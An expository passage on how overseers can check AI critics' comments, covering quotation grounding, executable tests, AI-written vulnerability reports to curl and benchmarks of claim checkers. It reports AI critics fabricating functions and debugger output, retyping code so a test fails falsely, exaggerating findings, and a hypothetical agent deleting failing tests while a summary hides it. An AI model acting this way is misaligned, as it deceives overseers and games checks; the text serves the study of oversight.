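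A third problem arises when the critic reaches its conclusion first and finds the quotation afterwards. Most research has measured whether a citation supports a statement, but this check does not reveal the problem. Early examples include GopherCite, a model DeepMind trained in 2022 to back its answers with verified quotes, and ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. According to Wallat and colleagues, recent evaluations typically use an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

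Some systems write an answer first and then run a separate search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Command R+ had a better chance of citing faithfully, because it has the documents in its context when it writes its citations. Even so, in their test with inserted phrases, it cited 55% of the altered documents that it had previously cited for other information.

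The test used factual questions with short answers, and critiques may differ. But a critic could easily decide from a paper's title that the work is unoriginal, and then look for a sentence to quote in support. Asking for the quotation before the comment is an easy precaution, because the critic then writes the comment with the passage already chosen. The critic could still settle on its verdict first and choose a passage to fit.

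### Measuring which passages mattered

Researchers have also tried to measure directly which parts of the supplied text, if any, led a model to generate a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem context attribution. Its method works on top of existing language models and can help people verify what a model has written.

The basic idea is to remove a passage and see how much less likely the comment becomes. For a comment c, an artifact A and a passage s, one simple measure is

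influence(s) = log P(c | A) − log P(c | A without s).

Suppose a critic has a 20% chance of writing comment 1 when it receives the whole averaging function, and a 1% chance when the last line is missing. The influence of that line is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.01), or about 3.0. If removing a quoted passage doesn't change the chance of the comment, the passage's influence is zero, and the critic may have quoted it without relying on it.

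A passage may also be redundant. If a paper reports its sample size in both the abstract and the methods section, removing either mention changes little, even though the critic relied on the paper. The overseer can detect this only by removing passages in combination. A document of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, so any practical method has to use a small sample of them. The model has to run again for each combination, and the overseer needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which not every provider supplies.

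A comment can be false even if the line it quotes strongly influenced it. The critic saw the division in the last line of the averaging function and overlooked the check above it, so that line probably has a strong influence on comment 2 even though the comment is false. Measuring influence is therefore best for finding quotations that played no part in a comment, and a separate check is still needed to see whether a quotation supports the comment.

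### Evidence that runs

Comment 1 predicts a particular wrong result, so the critic can turn it into a test. In this example, the function is in a file called `scores.py`.

```python
import io
from scores import average_score

def test_ignores_blank_rows():
    assert average_score(io.StringIO("80\n\n100\n")) == 90
```

Here `io.StringIO` makes a piece of text behave like an open file, and `\n` marks the end of a row. The test fails because the function returns 60. Comment 2 passed the quotation search, but a similar test refutes it, because the function returns `None` when given an empty file and does not crash.

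The most important line in the test is the second, which loads the function from the submitted file. Compare this script:

```python
import io

def average_score(file):
    rows = file.read().splitlines()
    return sum(float(r) for r in rows if r) / len(rows)

average_score(io.StringIO(""))
```

The critic's test crashes with a division-by-zero error, as comment 2 predicts. But the test runs on a copy of the function that the critic retyped, leaving out the two lines that handle an empty file. An overseer who receives only the error message can't tell that the crash came from this copy rather than the original function.

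The overseer's software should run the critic's test itself, on a fresh copy of the submitted version, and use a hash to confirm that the copy matches. The test should call the artifact's code and not define its own. It also has to fail for the right reason, since a test can fail because of a missing library, and one that consists of `assert False` fails on every program. As a control, the software can apply the critic's proposed correction and run the test again. If the test still fails, either the correction is wrong or the test was not measuring the fault.

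Running a test proves what the function does, but even a sound test depends on a judgement about what the function should do, in this case that it should not count missing scores as zero.

Critics of papers can use the same approach with numbers. If a table lists 45 of 60 patients as recovered but gives the recovery rate as 70%, a one-line calculation shows that the rate should be 75%. The program should take both counts directly from the paper's table, because a critic that misreads a number can do a correct calculation on the wrong data.

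Reading code and running it can each miss things the other would catch. In September 2025 a security researcher reported a flaw in an old part of curl that handled authentication for file transfers. The report described the faulty code accurately, but other faults had stopped that part from working at all, so an attacker could not have reached the flaw. Running the code might have revealed this. But Stenberg points out in *A new breed of analyzers* that developers can build curl in so many combinations that no one can run them all. He thinks AI tools found so many bugs partly because they read code that other tools had barely examined. An overseer who discards every comment that lacks a working test will lose such findings. It may be better to prioritize comments with working tests and list the rest separately.

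### AI-written reports to the curl project

The curl project has received AI-written critiques for years, and Stenberg has written about them in detail. The project paid for reports of security vulnerabilities from 2019 to the end of January 2026. Each report makes a claim about a known artifact, curl's source code, and the maintainers must decide whether that claim is true.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Stenberg describes a report from December 2023 about a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The report was neat and detailed, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow, then asked the reporter where it was. He closed the report after receiving several invented answers. Requiring the faulty line and a working test might have spared him the search.

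A report from May 2025 appeared to have much more evidence. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory. It included code for the server, a script to launch the attack, and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that the function where curl supposedly crashed did not exist in curl, and that the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

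In the report, the crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", which suggests a prediction more than a record. A patch for the server labels two versions of a file `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look like placeholders. Searching for the function's name would have been the quickest check. The search should have covered both curl and a separate networking library, because the function's name begins with that library's name.

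Reports like this took a lot of time to review. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5% of all submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. At the lower end, that is 1.5 person-hours per report, or about 30 person-hours for each genuine vulnerability.

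Useful AI-assisted reports began to arrive the same summer, the first valid one in August 2025 from Google's Big Sleep team. Soon afterwards a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the project long lists of findings, produced mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. Several of the findings that Stenberg reproduces pair a quotation with a precise location. One, about a bug more than a decade old, includes a quotation of an early exit at lines 205–207 of a file and an explanation that this exit skips the code at line 215 that releases a piece of memory. Anyone with the file can check this in a minute.

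By April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all involved AI, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the slop began. In October he added in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI reports now often included good reproducers (programs that trigger the reported fault) and that writing one now took "a prompt or two". Reproducers don't deserve all the credit for the improvement, because AI models and tools also got better. The project had also stopped paying for reports, although early data suggested that this made little difference.

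In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2. Like the fake HTTP/3 report, this one claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory. It came with a Docker image, a package containing everything needed to reproduce the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg describes the flaw in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) as one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. Both reports included a technical explanation and attack code, but only Tong's code worked against the real program.

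Two large AI scans of curl in 2026 found real problems but often exaggerated them, even when they supplied reproducers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the scan's notes, these had been confirmed by inspecting the source code again. The curl team accepted one of the five. Three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, this time with reproducers. The table compares these scans with all the reports the project had received under its payment scheme by January 2024, few of which came from AI.

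| Reports | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 415 reports up to January 2024 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |

The groups are not strictly comparable. The early reports came from many people hoping for money, each scan came from a single organisation, and the curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Still, 41 of the 45 OSS-Scanner reports identified a real problem, unlike the 2025 reports that described invented functions. The errors were mostly about how important the problem was. Stenberg complains that AI tools now construct strange combinations of options that no one is likely to use and treat the result as a security flaw. A reproducer proves that such a combination misbehaves, but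 not that the misbehaviour matters in practice.

One of the 45 reports was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. This is a good reason to examine a critic's proposed fix separately from its evidence.

In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg asks reporters to state which version they tested and to include a self-contained reproducer that the team can build and run. If the reporter leaves out the reproducer, the maintainers have to write it themselves, since they need a test for the fix anyway. The same advice suits people who oversee AI critics, because a critic can usually produce a test more easily than a person can investigate an unsupported claim.

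### Comments that no test can settle

Comments 1 and 2 both make predictions that a test can check, so Tantithamthavorn and colleagues go too far when they write that compiling or running code cannot validate review comments, because the comments are natural language. Their claim does hold for many comments about readability or design. No program can establish that a function has a confusing name, or that a different structure would be easier to maintain.

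Reviews of papers contain even more claims that a test cannot settle. A script can recompute a percentage, but it cannot determine whether a result is original, important or clearly explained. When a critic examines the record of an AI agent's actions, repeating those actions might not give the same result, because the websites and files the agent used may have changed since. So a quotation from the record is usually the best evidence available.

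Some faults can be tested for but appear only occasionally, for example when two parts of a program act in the wrong order. A test that triggers such a fault once is good evidence for the critic's comment, but the comment may still be right if a hundred runs trigger nothing. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in 100 independent runs.

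## Checking a critique claim by claim against the artifact

An overseer can use a checker that compares the critique with the artifact one claim at a time. The checker can assess whether a quoted passage supports the comment attached to it, which a quotation search cannot do. It can also assess the many comments on papers that make no testable prediction. The method comes from research on factual errors in AI-written text. FActScore, published in 2023, split AI-written biographies into short factual statements and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. MiniCheck, published in 2024, trained small models to judge whether a supplied document supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost of a large model.

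*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to reviews of scientific papers. Its pipeline splits a review into claims, searches the paper for relevant passages, and asks a model whether those passages support each claim. It returns each claim's label with the passages, so an editor can check the label without searching the paper.

Every step of checking a critique claim by claim can go wrong. Suppose a paper tests its method on two datasets in the main text and a third in an appendix. On the larger of the two main-text datasets, the method is less accurate than the baseline but faster. A critic writes: "The method is elegant, but the authors tested it on only two datasets and it loses to the baseline on the larger one, so the claim of robustness is unconvincing."

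### Splitting the critique into claims

The critic's sentence contains three claims that a reader can check against the paper. The critic states that the paper uses only two datasets and that the method loses on the larger one, and presupposes that the paper claims robustness.

Splitting a critique into claims easily loses context. Given only "It loses to the baseline on the larger one", the checker can't tell what "it" and "the larger one" are. In a real case from Duarte and colleagues, a reviewer complained that some test data came from only five books, and began the next sentence with "This makes it hard to validate". A program that splits at every full stop leaves "This" with nothing to refer to. Duarte and colleagues had a model keep the two sentences together, which preserves the meaning but leaves two assertions in one claim. The alternative is to rewrite each claim so that it stands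 alone, but this may drop a qualification such as "seems to".

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for this step. It wrote the best-formed claims of the three open tools they compared, but an AI judge found that only 45% of its claims made exactly one checkable assertion and 52% made sense without the surrounding text. It also recovered 59% of the claims in a reference list, compared with 82% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers accept the low recall because a missing claim only makes their benchmark smaller, while a badly formed one corrupts it. Recall matters more to an overseer, because a false claim that the splitter drops never gets checked. At about $0.29 per review, o4-mini seems worth paying for when a decision depends on the review.

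### Setting opinions aside

The pipeline has to separate factual claims from opinions, because no passage can show that a method is elegant. In the *Peerify* data, a model classified 444 of 800 claims as objective and 356 as subjective.

A sentence's form is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. Duarte and colleagues sort reviewers' remarks into restatements of the paper, evaluations, suggestions, questions, and general comments such as whether the paper suits the conference. In their worked example, the remark that the paper introduces an abbreviation twice "with conflicting definitions" is classed as a suggestion, although anyone with the paper can check it. Questions can contain false claims too. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, describe a reviewer who asked why the authors had set a threshold to 0.5 and not 0.7, when they had set it to 0.2. A filter that discards questions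 and suggestions would discard both remarks, so it is safer to extract each sentence's assumptions before deciding whether to set it aside.

### Finding the relevant passages

The papers in the *Peerify* data average about 21,000 tokens, and sending a whole paper to the checker for every claim is expensive. So the pipeline cuts the paper along its headings into passages of around 130 words and gives the checker the ten that best match the claim. This reduces the input to about 2,200 tokens. The search can look for shared words, or it can use numerical representations of the text to find similar meanings. A second model can then reorder the results.

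In the invented example, a search for "tested on only two datasets" would probably find the main experiments section. But it could miss the appendix if the appendix names the third dataset without using the word "dataset", and the checker would then label a false claim as supported. To check the claim about the larger dataset, the checker needs passages from two sections, because one gives the datasets' sizes and another gives the results.

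Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues measured how often the search fails by extracting 500 claims from the papers themselves, so that they knew where the support was. The best search method left the right section out of its top ten passages for nearly half of the claims. Using the same method, o4-mini still correctly labelled 90.4% of the claims as supported, probably because papers repeat their main points in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so another passage often served just as well. Accuracy rose to 98.8% when the researchers supplied the exact paragraph. Repetition probably helps less with a critic's claims, which often concern details that a paper mentions only once.

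### Deciding whether the passages support the claim

The checker then chooses one of four labels. The examples are from *Peerify*, except the last.

| Label | Claim | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The authors evaluate on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images | Experiments on CIFAR-100 |
| Partially supported | The method outperforms all baselines | It outperforms most of them |
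| Not supported | There is no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes | A section with an ablation study |
| Not determined | A rival laboratory published the idea first | Nothing about that laboratory |

In the invented example, the claim "it loses to the baseline on the larger one" is partially supported, because the method loses on accuracy but wins on speed. *HalluJudge* uses a stricter definition, which counts a partly correct claim as ungrounded. The "partially supported" label is more useful to an overseer if it comes with the reason, since "loses on accuracy only" may be all the overseer needs to know to make the decision.

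Sometimes the artifact doesn't state the answer, and the checker has to work it out. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe an AI comment on a Java program that recommended calling `isPresent()` on the result of a function. That only works if the result is an `Optional`, a container that may or may not hold a value. The code change never stated the result's type, but it called `.length()` on the result, which works on text but not on an `Optional`. Their AI judge used this to reject the comment. It also noted that the surrounding function does return an `Optional`, which probably caused the mistake.

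Checkers can also be too strict. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 errors on claims taken from the papers. In 83 of them (55%), the checker had the right passage but didn't rate the claim as fully supported because some detail, such as an exact count, wasn't repeated word for word. In another 54 (36%), the search had missed the passage, and in 13 the output was malformed. Every claim in this set is true of its paper, so a checker that always answered "supported" would score 100%, and the set can't be used to measure how often a checker accepts a false claim.

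### Accuracy on reviewers' claims

The 800 claims in the main *Peerify* benchmark come from reviews of 84 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, in 2024. The researchers tested five models as checkers: o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small Qwen models. The table gives the best accuracy among the five, next to the score for always giving the most common label.

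| Claims | Best checker | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| 500 taken from the papers | 90.4% | 100% |
| 800 from reviewers, labelled from the paper | 51.4% | 44.9% |
| 800 from reviewers, labelled from the authors' replies | 32.4% | 38.8% |
| 300 from reviewers, labelled by hand | 37.7% | 35.7% |

The best checker was at most a few points better on reviewers' claims than always giving the same answer, and in one case it was worse. Giving the checkers the whole paper barely helped on the hand-labelled claims. The checkers were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

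The researchers prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because a checker can score well on accuracy by always giving the same answer. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the four labels, so a checker has to do well on all of them. The best language models reached 0.45 to 0.50 on the sets whose labels took the paper into account. Three general-purpose entailment models never exceeded 0.24 on any set with any search method. They can't output "partially supported", and they can read only 512 tokens, so they often missed much of the evidence. The study didn't test a small model built for checking documents, such as MiniCheck, so it doesn't rule out small checkers in general.

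### Labels from authors and labels from the paper

The two automatic sets of labels measure different things. For one, two AI models read only the discussion between the reviewer and the authors, and labelled a claim as supported if the authors agreed with it. For the other, the same two models read only the paper. A person settled the models' disagreements both times.

Suppose a reviewer writes that a method is too slow for large datasets, and the authors reply that they agree and will mention it as a limitation. The discussion supports the claim, but if the paper reports no running times, the claim is "not determined" according to the paper. The paper can also support a criticism that the authors reject in the discussion, because authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to dispute accurate criticism.

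The two sets of labels agree on only 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9%. Two unrelated sets with the same label frequencies would agree on about 20%. This suggests that much of the agreement is coincidence, although Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 claims as a high-confidence subset.

The labels drawn from the paper are the relevant ones for groundedness, because an author's concession doesn't show that the paper contains what the reviewer described. By those labels, 359 of the 800 claims (45%) could not be settled from the paper, so even a perfect checker would give the overseer no verdict on nearly half of the reviewers' claims.

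Two annotators labelled 300 claims by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 271 cases (90.3%). The counts fit the automatic labels drawn from authors' replies. A caption in the paper says the labels were drawn from the manuscript, which can't be right because the comparison includes 117 "partially supported" labels and the manuscript set has only 93 in total. The 90.3% is therefore evidence for the labels from authors' replies, and the labels drawn from the manuscript lack a comparable check. The low accuracy on hand-labelled claims may also be partly because the checkers judged from the paper while the labels follow what the authors said.

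### Errors inserted into reviews

Lin and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by creating the errors themselves. They collected 12,000 papers with 38,063 human reviews from the same two conferences. They then used a model to rewrite sentences in the reviews so that each contained one of 205 types of error, such as a wrong number, a swapped name or an exaggeration. A detector has to identify whether a review, or a single sentence, contains such an error.

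The table shows accuracy on reviews from NeurIPS 2024. About half of the reviews and a third of the sentences contained an error, so always answering "no error" would score roughly 50% on reviews and 67% on sentences.

| Detector | Whole review | Single sentence |
|---|---|---|
| True-NLI, an entailment model | 52% | 54% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a specialised hallucination detector | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 58% | 80% |
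| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on this task | 90% | 94% |

The ready-made verifiers were close to chance on whole reviews, and prompted language models did much better on sentences than on reviews. Lin and colleagues suggest that one false sentence is easy to miss among the sound ones. False alarms also accumulate over a review, which averages 27 sentences. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences would flag at least one sentence in 75% of flawless reviews (1 − 0.95²⁷). GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the reviews with errors, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 73% of those without, which is close to that 75%. A checker should therefore report on individual claims, because a single verdict on a whole review is more often wrong and doesn't show where the problem is.

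Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on whole reviews from 63% to 90%. Even a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters reached 84%, far above GPT-5.2. The gains largely held when the researchers trained on one conference and tested on the other, and when a different model inserted the errors.

Still, the same method produced both the training and test errors. The model that inserted them received the original sentence and a type of error, but not the paper. An automatic check then confirmed only that the sentence's meaning had changed. A detector could therefore score well by learning the typical wording of altered sentences, much as the text-only model in the *Mirage* study learned to answer questions about X-rays it never received. Testing the detector without the paper would show how much it relies on wording, but Lin and colleagues do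 not report such a test.

### Twenty real errors in 1,161 reviews

To test detectors on real errors, two experts first compared 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers under review and found 20 reviews (1.7%) that contained a false claim. The researchers then ran several detectors on the same reviews. The fine-tuned detectors had trained only on artificial errors in ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Real errors found | False alarms among 1,141 sound reviews | Precision |
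|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 of 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 of 20 | 337 (29.5%) | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 of 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

The fine-tuned detector found every error, yet more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. The reason is that errors were so rare. If a share π of reviews contain an error, and a detector catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

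precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

Here π = 0.017, r = 1 and f = 0.221, which gives a precision of 7.4%. If half the reviews had contained an error, the same detector's precision would have been 82%. Benchmarks with equal numbers of good and bad examples therefore make a detector look far more useful than it will be in practice. At the real error rate, at least half of this detector's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than 1.8% of sound reviews.

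A person has to check each flagged review against its paper. If each check takes 20 minutes, the 272 flagged reviews take about 91 hours, 84 of them spent on reviews with nothing wrong. Checking all 1,161 reviews would take 387 hours, so the detector still saves about three quarters of the work, which could be worthwhile if missing an error has serious consequences. But a person who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next flag without opening the paper. Returning the exact claim and the relevant passages with each flag would make checking faster and skipped checks less likely.

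Without any special training, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 20 reviews, 17 of them correctly. With so few real errors, the difference between finding 17 and finding 20 could be chance. Lin and colleagues propose using the fine-tuned detector as a first screen and leaving the decision to a person or a stronger model. That would cut the number of reviews the stronger model has to check by about three quarters. But if Opus still missed the same three errors, the combination would find no more errors than Opus alone.

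The table also shows that fine-tuning helped much less on real reviews than on artificial errors. On real reviews, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B raised a quarter fewer false alarms and caught one more error. One would expect this gap if part of the benchmark gain came from recognising how the inserted errors sound.

A separate check suggests that most of the false alarms were not real errors that the experts had overlooked. Experts examined 200 consecutive flags that a fine-tuned detector had raised on a larger set of NeurIPS reviews, and confirmed only 11, or 5.5%. The confirmed errors varied in importance. One reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, which hardly matters. Another misread "maximax" as "minimax" and claimed that the paper contradicted itself.

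Checking each claim separately does not remove the problem. The human reviews that Duarte and colleagues collected contain about 23 claims each. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of sound claims, independently of one another, it would still raise a false alarm on about a fifth of sound reviews (1 − 0.99²³). When errors are this rare, it makes sense to tell a checker to flag only clear contradictions of the paper, although it will then miss some false descriptions.

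All these figures concern human reviewers, and AI critics may make errors much more often. In the Atlassian data, 32 of 143 AI comments (22%) were ungrounded. At that rate, a detector with the fine-tuned model's recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 57%. The same detector's precision falls as critics improve.

### When a reviewer repeats the paper's exaggeration

While inspecting flags, Lin and colleagues noticed a kind of false alarm that occurs because papers often exaggerate and reviewers often repeat the exaggeration in their summaries. If the abstract calls a method a breakthrough and the reviewer writes that the paper presents a breakthrough, the detector may flag the reviewer for a claim that the results don't support, even though the reviewer accurately reported what the paper says.

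The researchers do not say how many false alarms had this cause. Exaggeration was one of the error types in the detector's training data, so the detector may have learned to treat inflated wording as a sign of error, whoever wrote it first. Genuine exaggeration by a reviewer can look very similar. One reviewer wrote that a method beat the state of the art on every benchmark, but the authors had claimed this for only three.

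A checker can handle both cases by treating "the paper claims X" and "X is true" as separate claims. A sentence in the abstract is enough to support the first, but the second needs support from the results. The distinction matters because an overseer who reads only the critique can't tell whether "the method is robust" is the critic's conclusion or the authors' own claim, unless the critic attributes it to the authors. If the critic states it as a fact, flagging it is useful even though the words came from the paper.

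### Checking code review comments at Atlassian

Comments on code are usually much shorter than reviews of papers, so a checker can often assess a whole comment at once. In *HalluJudge*, by Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, a judge receives the whole comment and the code change, and scores how badly they match.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 as judges, each with four types of prompt. The simplest was a direct request for a score. Another added five examples, and a third prescribed a series of steps. The most elaborate, called tree of thought, had the model look for evidence that the comment fits the code, look for evidence that it doesn't, match each claim to particular lines, consider whether the comment goes beyond the code change, and then weigh the results.

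Two researchers labelled 143 comments from 97 code changes, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 3 with the tree-of-thought prompt matched their labels best, with precision, recall and F1 all at 0.85. The direct prompt reached an F1 of 0.82. These scores are probably averages over grounded and ungrounded comments, because a single run can't have a recall of 0.85 on the 32 ungrounded comments (finding 27 gives 0.84, and finding 28 gives 0.88). Performance on the ungrounded comments alone may therefore be lower.

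The paper's summary pairs an F1 score of 0.85 with an average cost of $0.009 per comment, but the two figures come from different prompts. The direct prompt costs $0.009 with Gemini 3, and the higher-scoring tree-of-thought prompt costs about $0.014. For 40,000 comments a month, the direct prompt would cost roughly $360 and the tree-of-thought prompt $560. Neither amount is likely to matter much to a company of Atlassian's size, so the tree-of-thought prompt seems worth the extra cost.

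The researchers also compared the judge with developers' reactions to 557 comments and report that 67% of its assessments agree with developers' preferences. This figure is the average of two others. Of the comments the judge considered grounded, 69% had received a thumbs-up, and of the comments with a thumbs-up, the judge considered 65% grounded.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because 66% of all rated comments had a thumbs-up. A judge that approved every comment would score 66% on the first measure and 100% on the second, for an average of 83%. The figures also imply that about 62% of the comments the judge rejected had a thumbs-up, not far below the 69% for those it approved.

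Developers' reactions are an imperfect test of groundedness. A developer may like a suggestion that goes beyond the code change, or click the thumbs-up out of politeness. But Tantithamthavorn and colleagues propose using the judge to filter comments before developers see them, and on these figures that would have removed about 130 of the 370 comments that developers liked. Showing the judge's objection next to the comment would avoid that loss, and developers could quickly check the objection against the code in front of them.

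## Claims that something is missing

Critics often object to what an artifact lacks, such as a baseline in a paper or input validation in a program. *PaperCritic* lists missing baselines, ablations, datasets and proof steps among the points that can count against a paper's soundness. Some claims of absence are less obvious. "The authors tested it on only two datasets" means that the paper contains no third one, and "How did you choose the threshold?" usually implies that the explanation isn't in the paper. In the *ReviewScore* data, Ryu and colleagues found that 26.4% of the questions human reviewers asked were already answered in the paper.

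AI critics also call things missing when the paper contains them. The scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues wrote 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers, and 37 of these objected to this mistake. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. An expert replied that lines 489–496 of the paper describe such a correction, with an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the AI reviewers losing details when they summarised files that were too long for the model to take in at once.

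### One passage can refute the claim, but none can prove it

Confirming a claim that the artifact lacks something requires searching the whole artifact, because the claim is about every passage. A single passage is enough to refute it, or to prove a claim that the artifact contains something.

The checks described so far work poorly for claims that something is missing. The *HalluJudge* definition requires direct support, but no line of a program states that the program has no tests. Read literally, the definition makes every absence claim fail, including the true ones. A checker that looks for supporting passages has the same problem, which may partly explain why the labels in *Peerify* left 45% of reviewers' claims undetermined.

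Requiring a quotation doesn't help much either. The critic of the air pollution study accurately quoted a sentence about the paper's method for calculating future concentrations. The quotation showed that this sentence doesn't mention a correction, but not whether the rest of the paper does.

The claim also needs a definite scope. Suppose a critic writes of the averaging function from the first section, "The input is never validated." The function's five lines never check that each row is a number, but another file may check every upload before it reaches the function. Reading the five lines is enough to confirm that the function does not validate its input, but confirming that the program does not requires reading the rest of the program.

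### What an empty search shows

When a critic claims that a paper has no baseline and a checker's search finds none, either the claim is true or the search missed the baseline. Suppose the search finds an existing baseline 90% of the time, and half of all "no baseline" claims are true. Of 200 such claims, 100 are true, and the search finds nothing for all of them. The other 100 are false, and the search misses the baseline in 10 cases. So the search finds nothing for 110 claims, and 10 of those (9%) are false.

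More generally, if a share π of absence claims are true and the search finds an existing item with probability r, then

P(claim false | empty search) = (1 − π)(1 − r) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − r) + π].

| Search finds an existing item | Claim false, if half of such claims are true | Claim false, if a fifth are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 33% | 67% |
| 90% of the time | 9% | 29% |
| 99% of the time | 1% | 4% |

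The right-hand column describes a critic that calls things missing too readily. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence for such a critic's claims unless the search is very thorough.

A second search with the same 90% success rate would reduce the 9% to about 1%, but only if the searches fail independently, which they often won't. For example, if the paper calls its baseline a "comparison method", two searches for "baseline" will both miss it.

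*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026), which concerns records showing that an obligation was met, distinguishes between finding that the current retrieval returned no matching record and finding that no such record exists anywhere in the relevant collection. The second finding requires good reason to believe that the search covered the whole collection.

Language models tend to confuse not finding something with showing that it doesn't exist. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model has a list of titles, and none of them contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it holds only the top 20 search results or the papers from the main track, the answer is unknown.

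The researchers built 2,500 pairs of such cases, with the same question and listed facts but different coverage. Models from three families often answered "no" when the evidence was incomplete, especially when the text only implied that it was incomplete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with another, as the models more often answered "unknown" when "no" was justified. A checker that receives ten retrieved passages also has incomplete evidence, and may well treat those passages as the whole paper.

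### Whether models notice removed text

A critic can also miss a real gap. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71%. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems but only 31% on code changes, where no model exceeded 40%. The difficulty was specific to omissions. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested detected them with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86% in code changes.

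Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to others, because a deleted line leaves no text to attend to. As evidence, they report that putting a marker reading "missing line" at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes from 36% to 65%. But the marker also showed the model where to look, so the improvement doesn't prove their explanation.

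These models are now well over a year old. An overseer who has both versions should use an ordinary file-comparison program, which solves the task exactly. Critics usually have only the version with the gap, which makes their problem harder.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested newer models in that situation. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it, and gave the systems only the edited papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, no system pointed out that one paper lacked the details of its preregistration (the plan researchers file before a study) and the statement that its authors had reported all measures and exclusions, both of which Litvak had removed. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors reported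 only the results that suited them.

The systems caught some deletions, and Litvak doesn't give separate detection rates for deletions and alterations. An AI model also matched comments to the planted errors, and a person only spot-checked the matches. The seven misses therefore suggest that deletions are harder to catch than alterations, but don't show how much harder.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured this more directly with answer keys, the lists of answers that a grader should accept. Models reviewing a key detected a wrongly added answer six to seven times as often as a wrongly omitted one. To detect an omission, the reviewer has to think of the missing answer independently instead of questioning one that is already in the key.

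### Summaries in which every sentence is true

A summary can mislead by omission even when the artifact supports every sentence. Suppose an AI agent asked to repair a program changes the code, sees three tests fail, and deletes them. The remaining 44 pass. A critic summarises the log as "The agent corrected the calculation and ran the test suite. All tests passed." Both sentences pass a claim-by-claim check. The overseer accepts the repair, but would not have accepted it if the summary had mentioned the deleted tests.

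Such a summary needs two measures:

support = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

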